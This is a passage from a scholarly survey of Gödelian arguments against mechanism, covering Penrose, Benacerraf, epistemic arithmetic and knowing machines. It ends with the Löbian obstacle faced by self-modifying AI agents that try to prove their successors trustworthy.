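5. I have now established that if I am *F*, then *G*(*F′*) is true. Since *F* captures all my methods of proof, *F* proves this conditional as well.
6. *F′* has "I am *F*" as an axiom, so *F′* proves *G*(*F′*).
7. Line 6 contradicts line 4. So I am not *F*, and the same reasoning works for any other formal system.

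Chalmers thought this argument much better than Lucas's and complained that Penrose had buried it at the end of a chapter. He thought its first line should be "I *know* that I am *F*", and its conclusion that nobody could ever discover which system they are. Penrose replied that merely supposing "I am *F*" is enough, which makes the conclusion stronger.

Chalmers finds the fault in line 2, where the reasoner claims to know that their own reasoning is sound. He gives a proof, suggested by Daryl McCullough, that this claim leads to a contradiction even without the assumption "I am *F*". The proof follows the derivation of Gödel's second theorem, with "I believe" in place of "*F* proves". It assumes that the reasoner can do basic arithmetic, draws simple logical consequences, and is aware of what they believe.

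The diagonal construction produces a sentence *S* that is equivalent to "I do not believe *S*". If I believed *S*, I would also believe that I do not believe it. Since I am aware of my own beliefs, I would also believe that I do believe it, so my beliefs would be inconsistent. Therefore, if my beliefs are consistent, I do not believe *S*, and *S* is true. But if I am also certain that my beliefs are consistent, I conclude that *S* is true. I then believe *S*, so my beliefs are inconsistent.

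This proof does not assume that a computer could produce my beliefs, so it applies equally to a mind that no machine could match. If Penrose's other premises already contradict one another, the contradiction in line 7 is no reason to reject the supposition that I am *F*.

Penrose replied that a thinker can trust itself if it limits the kind of sentence it asserts. He imagines a system that asserts a P-sentence exactly when that sentence is true, and asserts nothing else. No computer could do this, but the idea is coherent. Such a system can privately reflect that all its assertions are true, because this reflection is not a P-sentence, so the system never asserts it. The sentence "this system does not assert this sentence" is not a P-sentence either, so it creates no paradox.

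The restriction removes the paradox, but it also blocks line 5. A system that asserts only P-sentences cannot prove "if I am *F*, then *G*(*F′*) is true", because neither that conditional nor "I am *F*" is a claim that some computation runs forever. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, finds the same problem with limiting the argument to arithmetical sentences.

The longer version in the 1994 book avoids this difficulty. Its robots assert only P-sentences, but they may assert them on the hypothesis that a particular procedure produced the robots. Everything they would firmly assert on that hypothesis forms a list. If the robots are certain that, given the hypothesis, everything on the list is true, they will also assert the list's Gödel sentence. That sentence is a P-sentence, so it belongs on the list, which makes the list inconsistent.

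This version escapes Chalmers's proof because it needs the assumption that a computer could produce the list. Its weak point is the certainty it attributes to the robots. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent machine that draws the consequences of its certainties cannot be certain that all of them are true. Penrose holds that human mathematicians have this certainty and are right to have it, and he infers that they are not machines. A mechanist will deny that they have it, or that they are right to.

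### The Knower paradox and theories of truth

Knowledge produces a similar puzzle, called the Knower paradox. Schwarz derives it in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* from two principles that seem hard to give up: whatever I know is true, and I can come to know something by proving it from premises I know. Take a sentence *N* that is equivalent to "I do not know *N*". If I knew *N*, it would be true, and then I would not know it. So I do not know *N*, which means *N* is true. I have now proved *N* from premises I know, so by the second principle I know *N*, which contradicts the conclusion that I do not.

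Stern shows that Penrose's new argument relies on versions of the same two principles. Line 2 requires everything humanly provable to be true, and line 5 requires whatever I have just proved to count as humanly provable. John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the 1960s that any theory with both principles and a little arithmetic is inconsistent. Gödel was aware of the difficulty, and Stern quotes his remark to Hao Wang that clearing up such paradoxes would yield a clear proof that the mind is not a machine.

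Several logicians, including Per Lindström in 2001, have since examined whether clearing them up would help Penrose's new argument. Stewart Shapiro argued in 2003 that the argument seems to need notions of truth and knowability that apply to every sentence, including sentences about truth and knowability. Without restrictions on these notions, the premises are inconsistent. The usual restrictions either break the argument or add assumptions that a mechanist can reject.

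Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, analyses Penrose's argument in a system called DTK. This system has the kind of truth the argument needs, because it lets "true" and "provable by the idealised mind" apply to sentences that contain those expressions. DTK proves Gödel's 1951 conclusion that either no machine matches the idealised mind or there are mathematical truths the idealised mind cannot prove. But Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK, which can neither prove nor refute either half of Gödel's conclusion. Adding stronger principles about provability does not change this.

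Stern constructed a theory of truth and provability in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but he does not recommend it as support for Penrose because the success depends on a pathological feature of the theory. Schwarz is more pessimistic and suspects that our ordinary concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief are slightly inconsistent. That would do little harm in everyday use, but it would make them a poor basis for a proof about minds. Koellner's result does not depend on this suspicion, since it needs only one natural and consistent way of making the argument precise that leaves its conclusion unproved.

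### How sound are mathematicians?

Even with the paradoxes set aside, Penrose's argument requires human mathematicians to be sound about P-sentences and to know that they are. Some cases in the history of logic test this directly.

Gottlob Frege spent decades trying to derive arithmetic from logic alone. One of his axioms implied that every property has a collection containing exactly the things that have it. In June 1902, while the second volume of his work was at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves. That collection is a member of itself exactly if it is not, so the axiom led to a contradiction. Frege added an appendix with a repair, but later logicians showed that the repair also fails.

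Other logicians besides Frege have published inconsistent systems. Alonzo Church published a new foundation for logic in 1932, and three years later his students Kleene and Rosser proved it inconsistent. Rosser later found a contradiction in the system of Quine's *Mathematical Logic* (1940).

As far as anyone knows, none of these logicians went on to assert false arithmetic, but applying Penrose's own step to their systems can produce a false P-sentence. A reader who trusted Frege's axioms in 1900 would have inferred the P-sentence that no contradiction follows from them, which is false. The step from trusting a system to asserting its consistency is only as reliable as the trust, and some of the best logicians of the period trusted inconsistent systems.

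The computer scientist Drew McDermott offered a different example, recounted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody exposed its error until Percy Heawood in 1890. This is weaker evidence than Frege's case, because mathematicians had accepted a bad proof of a theorem that turned out to be true.

Penrose regards all such mistakes as correctable. His argument is about an ideal, the P-sentences that humans could in principle perceive to be true, which he calls "unassailable" in the book. Given enough time, mathematicians can normally tell whether they have met this standard. Penrose adds that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, science would collapse too.

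"Unassailable" could mean whatever careful experts feel sure of at a given time, but Frege's case shows that such statements can be false. It could instead mean only what would survive all future correction. Those statements may well be true, but no one can identify them all in advance, and there may be no program that lists them. For example, the trial-and-error machine described earlier is an ordinary computer that in the long run keeps all the true P-sentences and drops all the false ones, yet no program can list the statements it keeps forever.

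Penrose allows that it may seem "not unreasonable" for mathematicians to be computational even though the ideal they strive for is not, but he then asks how mere computers could have access to such an ideal. Perhaps they can approach it as the trial-and-error machine does, by correcting mistakes without ever being sure that they have made the last one.

Penrose also argues from a finite set of the robots' assertions. He says that, short of something like a conspiracy, some computational procedure could remove all the errors from such a set. Some program certainly does, if only by containing a list of the correct answers. But the robots reach a contradiction only if they can also know which program that is, and nothing in the argument shows that they can. The worry about science does not help much either, because scientists can have excellent reasons for trusting the mathematics they use without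 a guarantee that covers every statement anyone will ever find compelling.

It is also unclear whose soundness Penrose's argument concerns. Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel’s Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose’s Theses*, quotes a passage from the 1989 book that treats all mathematicians as sharing one standard of proof, because an argument that convinces one will convince the rest. Avron objects that mathematicians have long disagreed about infinite collections and about which axioms to accept. Penrose set these disputes aside as concerning only very large sets, but they also affect the P-sentences that his argument is about. If one mathematician accepts an axiom about very large sets and another doubts it, the first will also accept that the axiom is consistent with the rest of set theory. This consistency claim is a P-sentence, and the second mathematician has no obvious way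 of knowing it.

### Collapse in the brain

If mathematical understanding is not computable and the brain produces it, then something physical in the brain is not computable. The philosopher Tim Maudlin doubted that this could show in behaviour, because a person's lifetime output is finite and some program could reproduce it. Penrose answered that by the same standard no finite set of observations could support any physical theory. He added that a program with stored answers to every possible line of questioning would need exponentially more memory than the person it imitates.

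His candidate for the process comes from quantum mechanics. A quantum object can be in a superposition, a combination of several states, but a measurement always yields just one of them. Physicists call the change from several states to one "collapse" and disagree about what it is. Penrose proposes that it is a real event caused by gravity. A mass in a superposition of two places corresponds to a combination of two different shapes of space-time. He holds that this combination is unstable, and that it collapses to one shape sooner when the gravitational difference between the two is greater.

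Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist, suggested that this could happen in the brain's microtubules, protein tubes that help give cells their structure and carry material inside them. In his and Penrose's joint theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), superpositions build up across the microtubules of many neurons and then collapse together, altering the connections between neurons. Any non-computable influence would lie in which state results from the collapse. Penrose admitted that he had no theory of how that state is selected, and that his reasons for expecting the selection to be non-computable were far from conclusive. In other physicists' related collapse models, the selection is random.

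Experiments can look for gravity-related collapse or for long-lived quantum states in microtubules, but finding either would not by itself show that the process is non-computable. Ordinary quantum mechanics includes superposition and entanglement, and a computer can still simulate it, however slowly. To test for non-computability, physicists would need a theory that specifies how nature selects among the superposed states. Chalmers separately objects that quantum events in microtubules seem no better able than computations to explain why there is conscious experience.

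An early objection was that patients who take colchicine, a gout treatment that breaks down microtubules, stay conscious. Penrose and Hameroff replied that little of the drug enters the brain and that most microtubules in neurons are unusually stable. Animals that received colchicine directly in the brain also appeared to remain conscious, though they developed a kind of dementia.

The best-known objection is that the brain is too warm and wet for delicate quantum states. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that contact with the surroundings would destroy superpositions in the brain at least ten billion times faster than neurons fire. Scott Hagan, Jack Tuszynski and Hameroff answered in 2002 that he had assumed much larger separations than Orch OR requires. They calculated that superpositions would last about ten million times longer than he had found, which is still far short of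 the roughly 25 milliseconds the theory requires. To explain how they could last long enough, they suggested ways the cell might shield its microtubules. In 2025 Nick Mavromatos, Andreas Mershin and Dimitri Nanopoulos published a model in which quantum states in microtubules last about a millionth of a second, which is much longer than Tegmark calculated but still thousands of times too short for Orch OR.

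Other physicists have looked for the collapse itself. In the most developed model of gravity-related collapse, due to Penrose and Lajos Diósi, charged particles jitter slightly and give off faint radiation. Sandro Donadi and colleagues searched for this radiation with a germanium detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory, under a mountain in Italy, and reported in 2020 that there was too little of it for the simplest version of the model. The result does not rule out versions with an adjustable length if that length is large enough. Penrose's own proposal gives only an estimate of how long a superposition lasts. It does not predict the radiation, so the experiment does not rule it out, but the lack of such a prediction also makes it harder to test.

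The evidence from living animals is indirect. In 2024 a group at Wellesley College gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and found that they took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under the anaesthetic isoflurane. Michael Wiest, a member of the group, argued in a 2025 review that this and other findings support a quantum account of consciousness. The result suggests that microtubules are involved in how isoflurane works. But microtubules transport material within neurons and help maintain the cells' structure, so the delay could have an entirely classical cause.

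## The mechanist reply: a machine can know itself only in part

A mechanist can accept Gödel's theorems and hold that people have the same limits as machines. Alan Turing gave an early version of this reply in a February 1947 lecture about the computer he was designing (reprinted in Copeland 2004, *The Essential Turing*). He considered the objection that, for some logical systems, no machine can sort the provable formulas from the unprovable ones. According to this objection, a machine built to do so must sometimes fail to answer, while a mathematician would look for new methods of proof and ought to reach a decision eventually.

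Turing replied that the machine deserved "fair play". Its builders could let it give an occasional wrong answer instead of no answer. Mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new techniques, and their colleagues give them another chance. Turing concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and that the theorems do not limit the intelligence of a machine that is allowed to make mistakes.

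The slogan is a little too strong. The theorems rule out a machine that answers every such question and never errs, but a machine that stayed silent whenever it lacked a proof could be infallible and still do a great deal of mathematics. Turing's reply, though, depends only on the fact that nobody has shown that people can answer every such question without error either.

In 1950 Turing noted that for any question-answering machine, there are questions about machines, such as "will this machine ever answer yes to any question?", that it must either get wrong or never answer. Critics had asserted that the human intellect has no such limits, but offered no proof. Turing also distinguished errors of functioning, such as an electrical fault, from errors of conclusion. A machine that generalises from examples will sometimes reach a false conclusion while working as its designers intended. Lucas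 later overlooked this possibility when he compared human contradictions to a machine's occasional malfunctions.

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1996), written around 1951, Turing described the machines he expected instead. They would sometimes make mistakes and sometimes make new and very interesting statements. He thought their statements would be true more often than chance would explain, though he doubted that anyone could make this claim exact. Producing every truth eventually would not be enough, because a machine that printed every possible sentence would do that too.

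### Gödel's disjunction

In a lecture to the American Mathematical Society, Gödel set out what he thought the theorems imply about minds. He gave it on 26 December 1951, according to *The Ethics of Logic*, and it appeared in print only in 1995. He distinguished objective mathematics (all true mathematical statements) from subjective mathematics (all those the human mind can prove). Koellner takes this mind to be an idealised one that proves only truths and has none of the limits and defects of actual people.

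No sound formal system captures objective mathematics, since each one misses the true statement of its own consistency. For subjective mathematics the argument, as *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* reconstructs it, gives a weaker result:

1. Suppose that some machine prints exactly the arithmetical statements that the idealised mind can prove.
2. All these statements are true, so the machine's output is consistent.
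3. By the second incompleteness theorem, the machine never prints the sentence stating that its output is consistent, although this sentence is true.
4. The mind therefore cannot prove the sentence. It cannot refute it either, because it proves only truths.

So either no machine matches the idealised mind in arithmetic, or some arithmetical statement is absolutely undecidable, meaning that this mind can neither prove nor refute it by any method. Gödel described the undecidable statements as problems about whole-number solutions of polynomial equations. He pointed out that both alternatives could be true.

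Absolute undecidability is much stronger than the undecidability of a Gödel sentence in one system, because another system can prove that sentence. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but second-order arithmetic, which also deals with sets of numbers, can. Third-order arithmetic proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and the series continues up through set theory.

This series helps to explain Gödel's remark that a mind equivalent to a machine would be "unable to completely understand its own functioning" and would mistake this inability for boundlessness. Whenever such a mind recognised a system as sound, it could go beyond that system by asserting its consistency. The one system it could not surpass would be its own, which it could not recognise as sound, so it would seem to itself to have no limit. A machine in Lucas's position would therefore share his experience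 of defeating every machine that someone puts in front of him and can show to be sound.

The remark does not specify which part of its functioning the machine fails to understand. In a later conversation Gödel said that either we do not know the exact specification of the machine or we do not know that it works correctly. In the terms used earlier, the machine may fail at self-description or at self-certification. A person could in principle read a complete printout of their own program and lack only a proof that everything it produces is true.

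Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no absolutely undecidable statements exist, but he did not think he could prove either. He also argued that both alternatives count against materialism. If no machine matches the mind, then the mind's working cannot be reduced to that of the brain, which seems to be a finite machine made of neurons. If there are absolutely undecidable statements, then mathematics is not a human creation, because creators know all the properties of what they create. The second inference is doubtful, since the people who made up the rules of chess did not thereby know whether White can always force a win.

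Lucas's conclusion follows from the disjunction only if the idealised mind can recognise the consistency of whatever machine is proposed. Koellner used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to show in 2018 how much this assumes. The hypothesis is equivalent to a P-sentence, a claim that a particular computation never halts, so Peano arithmetic with the hypothesis as an extra axiom is consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true. Nobody knew then whether that system was consistent. The same construction works for every P-sentence, so a mind that could judge the consistency of every system could judge the truth of every P-sentence. No machine can do that, so an argument that starts by crediting the mind with this power assumes its conclusion.

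### "If I am a machine, I cannot establish which one"

Paul Benacerraf, a philosopher at Princeton, turned Gödel's remark into a detailed reply to Lucas in 1967. Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, a reprint of that paper, tries to build the best possible version of Lucas's argument and then checks what it establishes. He considers a reasoner who proves only truths, and supposes that for some machine *M* three things hold:

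- the reasoner can prove that *M* handles basic arithmetic;
- the reasoner can prove that everything *M* prints follows from things the reasoner can prove;
- *M* prints everything that follows from things the reasoner can prove.

The reasoner can argue that whatever follows from truths is consistent, so *M*'s output is consistent. Knowing *M*'s program, the reasoner can write this conclusion as a sentence of arithmetic, Con(*M*). The reasoner has proved Con(*M*), so by the third supposition *M* prints it. By Gödel's second theorem, *M* is then inconsistent. Since *M*'s output follows from what the reasoner can prove, the reasoner is inconsistent too, which is impossible for someone who proves only truths.

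The three suppositions therefore cannot all hold. Lucas rejected the third, which is the mechanist's claim, but a mechanist can consistently keep it and reject one of the others. Benacerraf concluded that "if I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one". He added that a machine's nature would then prevent it from obeying Socrates' injunction to know oneself.

To write Con(*M*), the reasoner needs *M*'s program, and a description such as "the machine inside this sealed box" does not supply it. Watching the box's output might never reveal the program either. The result is also slightly stronger than the slogan, because it holds even if *M* is somebody else and the reasoner suspects no personal connection with *M*. If *M*'s output happens to match the reasoner's, the reasoner cannot prove both that *M* handles arithmetic and that *M*'s output follows from what the reasoner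 can prove. One person who heard the argument told Benacerraf that it made psychology impossible. That would follow only if psychologists had to prove their theories with mathematical certainty, which no empirical science requires.

Lucas replied in 1968 that this defense saves mechanism by making it vacuous. If you ask Benacerraf's mechanist what machine you are, he can answer only "yourself". Lucas thought we need to worry about mechanism only if someone could, at least in principle, know our program and predict everything we do.

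But a claim can have content without naming an instance. A computer can prove that a large number has factors without finding any of them, and this is a definite fact about the number. Similarly, "some program produces everything you can prove" implies, by Gödel's disjunction, that there are arithmetical questions you could never settle. The argument also does not rule out other people discovering the program.

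Lucas also objects that the position is omega-inconsistent. A theory is omega-inconsistent if it proves that some number has a property but also proves, for each particular number, that it lacks the property. According to Lucas, Benacerraf holds that a person is some machine, although we can show for each machine that the person is not that one. Lucas assumes that he can check that the right machine's output is sound once someone names the machine. But Benacerraf's reasoner may be unable to check this for exactly one machine, the one that matches the reasoner. Settling the matter requires a theory that includes the mechanist's claim and a proof that the theory is omega-consistent.

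### Axioms for a knowing machine

In an appendix, Benacerraf gave a further reason to want a more careful theory: the principles behind his reconstruction seem to produce a contradiction by themselves, much as in the Knower paradox. Logicians avoided the problem by changing how they write "I know". In the paradox, knowledge is a property of the code numbers of sentences, so the diagonal construction can produce a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence". In epistemic arithmetic, which logicians including William Reinhardt and Stewart Shapiro developed in the 1980s, *K* is an operator that attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does, so the usual construction no longer applies.

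Read *Kφ* as "I know that *φ*", where the speaker is an idealised mathematician or machine. The theory contains the axioms of Peano arithmetic, with induction extended to properties that mention *K*, and four principles about knowledge:

- **Logic:** *Kφ*, whenever *φ* is true by logic alone.
- **Inference:** *K*(*φ* → *ψ*) → (*Kφ* → *Kψ*). Someone who knows a conditional and its first part also knows its second part.
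- **Truthfulness:** *Kφ* → *φ*. Whatever I know is true.
- **Reflection:** *Kφ* → *KKφ*. If I know something, I know that I know it.

The speaker also knows all these axioms. In particular, the theory contains *K*(*Kφ* → *φ*), which means I know that if I know *φ*, then *φ* is true. Being truthful and knowing that one is truthful are separate assumptions, and the results below depend on the difference.

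Number all programs that print lists of numbers, and let *W*ₑ be the set of numbers that program *e* prints. Let *φ*(*x*) be a formula with one blank, such as "program *x* runs forever". If the speaker is a machine, some program prints exactly the numbers *x* for which the speaker knows *φ*(*x*). Reinhardt wrote down two ways of knowing this:

- "I know that I am some machine": *K*∃*e*∀*x*(*Kφ*(*x*) ↔ *x* ∈ *W*ₑ).
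- "There is a machine that I know to be me": ∃*e* *K*∀*x*(*Kφ*(*x*) ↔ *x* ∈ *W*ₑ).

Here ∃*e* means "there is a program *e*" and ∀*x* means "for every number *x*". The formulas differ only in whether *K* comes before or after ∃*e*. Someone running a raffle knows that some ticket will win but usually doesn't know which one. Koellner suspects that overlooking this difference led people to think they had refuted mechanism.

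### Why a machine cannot know both its code and its truthfulness

Reinhardt proved that "there is a machine that I know to be me" contradicts the axioms. Aldini, Fano and Graziani (2015), in *A note on knowing machines*, give a short proof. It takes *φ*(*x*) to be "program *x* does not print the number *x*". Suppose that *e* is the program the machine knows to match its own knowledge of this formula, so that *e* prints exactly the numbers *x* for which the machine knows *φ*(*x*). Let *D* be the sentence *φ*(*e*), "program *e* does not print the number *e*". Then:

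1. *K*(*KD* ↔ not-*D*). The machine knows that program *e* prints *e* exactly if the machine knows *D*, and "program *e* prints *e*" is the negation of *D*.
2. *K*(*KD* → *D*). The machine knows that it is truthful.
3. *K*(not-*KD*). By lines 1 and 2, knowing *D* would make *D* both false and true, and the machine can work this out.
4. *KD*. By line 1, if the machine does not know *D*, then *D* is true. The machine can work this out as well, using line 3.
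5. Not-*KD*. Line 3 says that the machine knows this, and whatever it knows is true.

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other. The Knower paradox returns because a machine that knows its code can express "I know *D*" as an arithmetical statement about what a program prints, so *D* amounts to "I do not know *D*".

The proof needs both pieces of self-knowledge. A machine that does not know its code may still have a matching program *e*, which makes the equivalence in line 1 true, but the machine does not know that equivalence. A machine that knows its code but not its truthfulness knows line 1 but not line 2. It can see that *D* is true exactly if it does not know *D*, but cannot get further. Logicians have shown that both kinds of machine are possible.

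**A machine can know both that it is truthful and that it is a machine.** Reinhardt showed that the axioms are consistent with the speaker's being a machine, and conjectured that the speaker could also know that it is one. Timothy Carlson proved the conjecture in 2000. *Fast-collapsing theories* (Alexander, 2013) explains that the proof divides knowledge into stages, with *K*^α standing for what the machine knows after time α. What the machine knows at each stage depends only on axioms about earlier stages. It can therefore know, at a later stage, that everything it knew at an earlier one was true, without asserting the truth of what it knows at the later stage. The difficult part is to show that the stage labels can be removed. At certain widely spaced stages, the machine learns nothing new about sentences that mention only earlier stages, so the stages behave like a single kind of knowledge.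 Carlson needed deep results about transfinite ordinals to show this. Alexander found a more elementary proof of a weaker version, which drops the reflection principle and limits what the machine knows about inference.

Carlson's theorem also shows that the charge of omega-inconsistency is wrong. When its numerals stand for the ordinary whole numbers, his theory is true of a definite machine. That machine has a number, so a theory that refuted every claim of the form "I am machine number *j*" would be false of it.

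Koellner concludes that nobody can refute mechanism from these axioms, even with the standard rules for arithmetical truth added. The axioms appear to cover everything that Lucas, and Penrose in 1989, assumed. Carlson's machine knows that it is a machine, but not which one, so Aldini and colleagues go too far when they infer from the same results that if mechanism is true, we cannot know it with mathematical certainty.

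*A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander 2018) constructs the opposite case with Kleene's recursion theorem. For each number *n*, it gives a set of axioms containing Peano arithmetic, the principles of logic, inference and reflection, and a statement that the machine's knowledge is exactly what program *n* prints. The machine knows all these axioms. A computer can list everything that follows from them, and the listing program can be computed from *n*. By the recursion theorem, there is a number *n* for which program *n* prints exactly the consequences of the axioms that describe it, so the machine's statement about its own code is correct.

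The machine is also truthful. Alexander checks that each axiom is true when "I know" means "it follows from these axioms", so everything that follows from them is true. But the axioms do not include *K*(*Kφ* → *φ*) for every *φ*, the statement that the machine knows it is truthful, and the five-line proof above shows that adding it would create a contradiction. By Löb's theorem, the machine can know "if I know *P*, then *P*" only when it already knows *P*.

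Aldini and colleagues describe one case in which such a machine does know that its knowledge is sound. In effect, they replace "does not print" with "prints" in the formula above. The machine then knows that the resulting sentence, "program *e* prints the number *e*", is true if and only if it knows that sentence. They present this as awareness of soundness with respect to its own code. But the sentence is a Henkin sentence, one equivalent to its own provability, and Löb's theorem implies that the machine already knows it, so the example gives no assurance of soundness about anything else.

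This limit applies to what a machine knows about itself, and other machines may know more about it. Alexander reports that there are families of machines in which each one knows the exact code of every machine in the family and knows that all those ranked below it are truthful. No such family exists if the ranking descends forever and the machines also know some basic facts about ordinals. Researchers in AI safety met a related obstacle when they asked how a machine could prove that its successor is trustworthy.

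### Error, time and learning

These theorems are about a knower that never makes an error of conclusion, because the truthfulness principle rules such errors out. Turing wanted to drop that condition. If *K* meant "I am firmly convinced", the principle would be false of every mathematician and of every machine that makes mistakes. Such a machine could still know its own code. It would have no reason to want a proof that all its convictions are true, because some are false. It could have good evidence that most of them are true, but epistemic arithmetic doesn't describe that kind of knowledge.

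The logic principle also gives the knower unlimited time and memory. Koellner notes that most logical truths contain more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe, so no actual person or computer could write them down. He grants the principle to make the case against mechanism as strong as possible, but doubts that the idealisation is legitimate. The stages in Carlson's proof continue past every finite number, so they are not moments in the life of a real machine either. An actual person proves a finite number of theorems, as Benacerraf says, and very many different programs would print the same ones. Finding out which program comes closest to describing a person would require studying the brain and behaviour, and the result would be an empirical theory.

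The knower also cannot learn, because its body of knowledge is fixed. Carlson's proof arranges that knowledge in stages, but the knower never withdraws anything. Turing imagined a machine that changes its own instructions until they are unrecognisable, like a pupil who has learnt much from a teacher and added more. He thought it would need contact with people to adapt to their standards. Lucas described people similarly in 1968, writing that a rational agent's output is at least a series of formal systems, which the agent revises on finding a contradiction. He argued that no formal rule could capture the principle behind the revisions. But a computer can revise its axioms too, as Rogers's trial-and-error machine would. At each point it can examine its earlier axioms and either reject them or judge them sound and add a statement of their consistency to its present ones. It has no proof that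 its present axioms are sound, but Frege also had no such proof for his when he sent his second volume to the printer.

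## The Löbian obstacle: a machine cannot prove its successor trustworthy

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff encountered the limit on self-certification while working on a different question. Yudkowsky had helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers worried that an AI far more capable than people could cause a catastrophe. Neither man doubted that machines could think. They expected that an AI would one day rewrite its own program many times, and they asked how it could keep its goals through the changes. They called an agent "tiling" if it approves building agents much like itself, with the same goals, which approve further agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

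### Why they wanted proofs

Yudkowsky announced the paper in a post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, where he argued that small risks add up over many modifications. If each modification independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the goals have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 modifications and less than a one-in-20,000 chance of surviving 10,000. Testing each new version on sample problems always leaves some such risk. A proof from true axioms leaves none, because everything that follows from true axioms is true, however many modifications came before. The axioms could still be false, but the AI takes that risk only once, not with every modification.

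The calculation assumes that nobody can detect and undo a bad modification, so it applies only to changes that could be catastrophic, the kind Yudkowsky had in mind. He suggested proof for certain kinds of modification at some stages of development, and thought proof suited computer chips because they behave predictably. Others had already proposed self-modification by proof. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) cites Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a design that rewrites parts of its own code only after an internal search finds a proof in favour of the change. Yudkowsky considered Schmidhuber's criterion underspecified.

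He also warned that the paper's model was very far from how a realistic AI would work. Its agents reason in first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematical proof, which he called a poor fit for most real environments.

### Deriving the obstacle

Suppose an agent has a goal and a formal system *T* (usually called a "theory" in this literature) that contains arithmetic and some facts about the agent's surroundings. Let Safe(*b*) mean that carrying out action *b* does not harm the goal, and let □Safe(*b*) mean that *T* proves Safe(*b*). The agent carries out an action only after proving in *T* that the action is safe.

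The agent now considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory but is much better at finding proofs. Building it is an action too, so *T* must prove that it is safe. The agent might reason like this:

1. The successor's program lets it carry out an action *b* only if *T* proves Safe(*b*). The agent can establish this by reading the program.
2. For every action *b*, if *T* proves Safe(*b*), then *b* is safe. In symbols, □Safe(*b*) → Safe(*b*).
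3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

Line 2 creates the Löbian obstacle. By Löb's theorem, if *T* proves □Safe(*b*) → Safe(*b*), then *T* already proves Safe(*b*). Since line 2 covers every action, *T* would prove every action safe, including wiping the agent's memory. An agent with such a theory could approve its successor, but it would also approve anything else. If *T* also proved that some action is unsafe, *T* would be inconsistent.

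The agent could avoid line 2 by predicting each thing the successor will do and proving it safe in advance. But then the agent would have to find all the successor's proofs itself, and there would be little point in building something cleverer. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required that an agent be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what it will do. They named this requirement after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had argued that an author cannot predict what a character smarter than the author would do. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of such problems, uses the name "Vingean reflection" for trusting a future self to pursue one's goals when one cannot predict its actions in detail. Its example is a driver who plans a route before visiting a new city but trusts their future self to work out the individual steps.

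As the driver's case suggests, the problem arises even when an agent rewrites no code. An agent that leaves a decision until tomorrow also needs line 2, because it must trust proofs it has not yet found.

The agent can still prove a good deal about its successor, for instance that the successor has an exact copy of the goal and that its motors move only after it has found a valid proof. But the agent cannot infer "this action is safe" from "*T* proves this action safe". The people who chose *T* may be confident of that step on other grounds, just as most mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic (PA) is sound, but the agent's rule lets it act only on proofs in *T*. The knowing machines in the previous section have a similar limit, since one that knows its own code cannot also know that it is truthful.

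### How many generations trust can last

A theory can prove that a weaker theory is sound, so an agent might give each successor a slightly weaker theory than its own. Suppose *T*₀ is Peano arithmetic plus some facts about the agent's surroundings. *T*₁ is *T*₀ plus axioms stating that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, *T*₂ extends *T*₁ in the same way, and so on.

An agent that uses *T*₃ can approve a successor that uses *T*₂, because *T*₃ proves that whatever *T*₂ proves safe is safe. That successor can approve one that uses *T*₁, which can approve one that uses *T*₀. The agent with *T*₀ cannot approve another agent with *T*₀, so the chain ends after three successors, or after a thousand if the first agent uses *T*₁₀₀₀.

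Each successor can also prove less mathematics than its parent. *T*₁ proves that PA is consistent, and *T*₀ does not. Logicians have found less artificial examples, such as the hydra game, in which a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster that grows new ones after each cut. The player eventually kills every hydra, no matter which heads they cut. PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height but not for all heights at once, whereas *T*₁ can prove it for all heights.

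Starting with an infinitely strong theory does not help. Let *T*_ω combine all the theories in the series, so that it proves each of them sound. An agent that uses *T*_ω must still give its successor a particular theory from the series, perhaps number one billion, and each later successor must use a lower-numbered one. Transfinite ordinals provide longer series, but every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

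### The paper's own constructions

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to continue the pattern without weakening the theory each time. One reverses the series, so that *T*₀ trusts *T*₁, *T*₁ trusts *T*₂, and so on without end. The simplest version is inconsistent. Adding 1 to every index in a *T*₀ proof turns it into a *T*₁ proof, and *T*₀ can prove this. Since *T*₀ trusts *T*₁, it would also trust its own proofs, and by Löb's theorem it would prove everything.

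An added condition blocks this. Theory number *n* trusts the next theory only if *n* is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set theory. PA can check the condition for any particular *n*, and if ZF is consistent the condition always holds, so each theory does trust the next. But PA cannot prove that the condition holds for every *n*, since that would amount to proving ZF consistent, so *T*₀ can no longer add 1 to the indices of an arbitrary proof.

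The drawback is that *T*₀ proves a false statement. It proves that it would be inconsistent if the condition held for every *n*. It therefore proves that the condition fails for some *n*, and hence that ZF is inconsistent. *T*₀ is consistent but unsound, like PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent.

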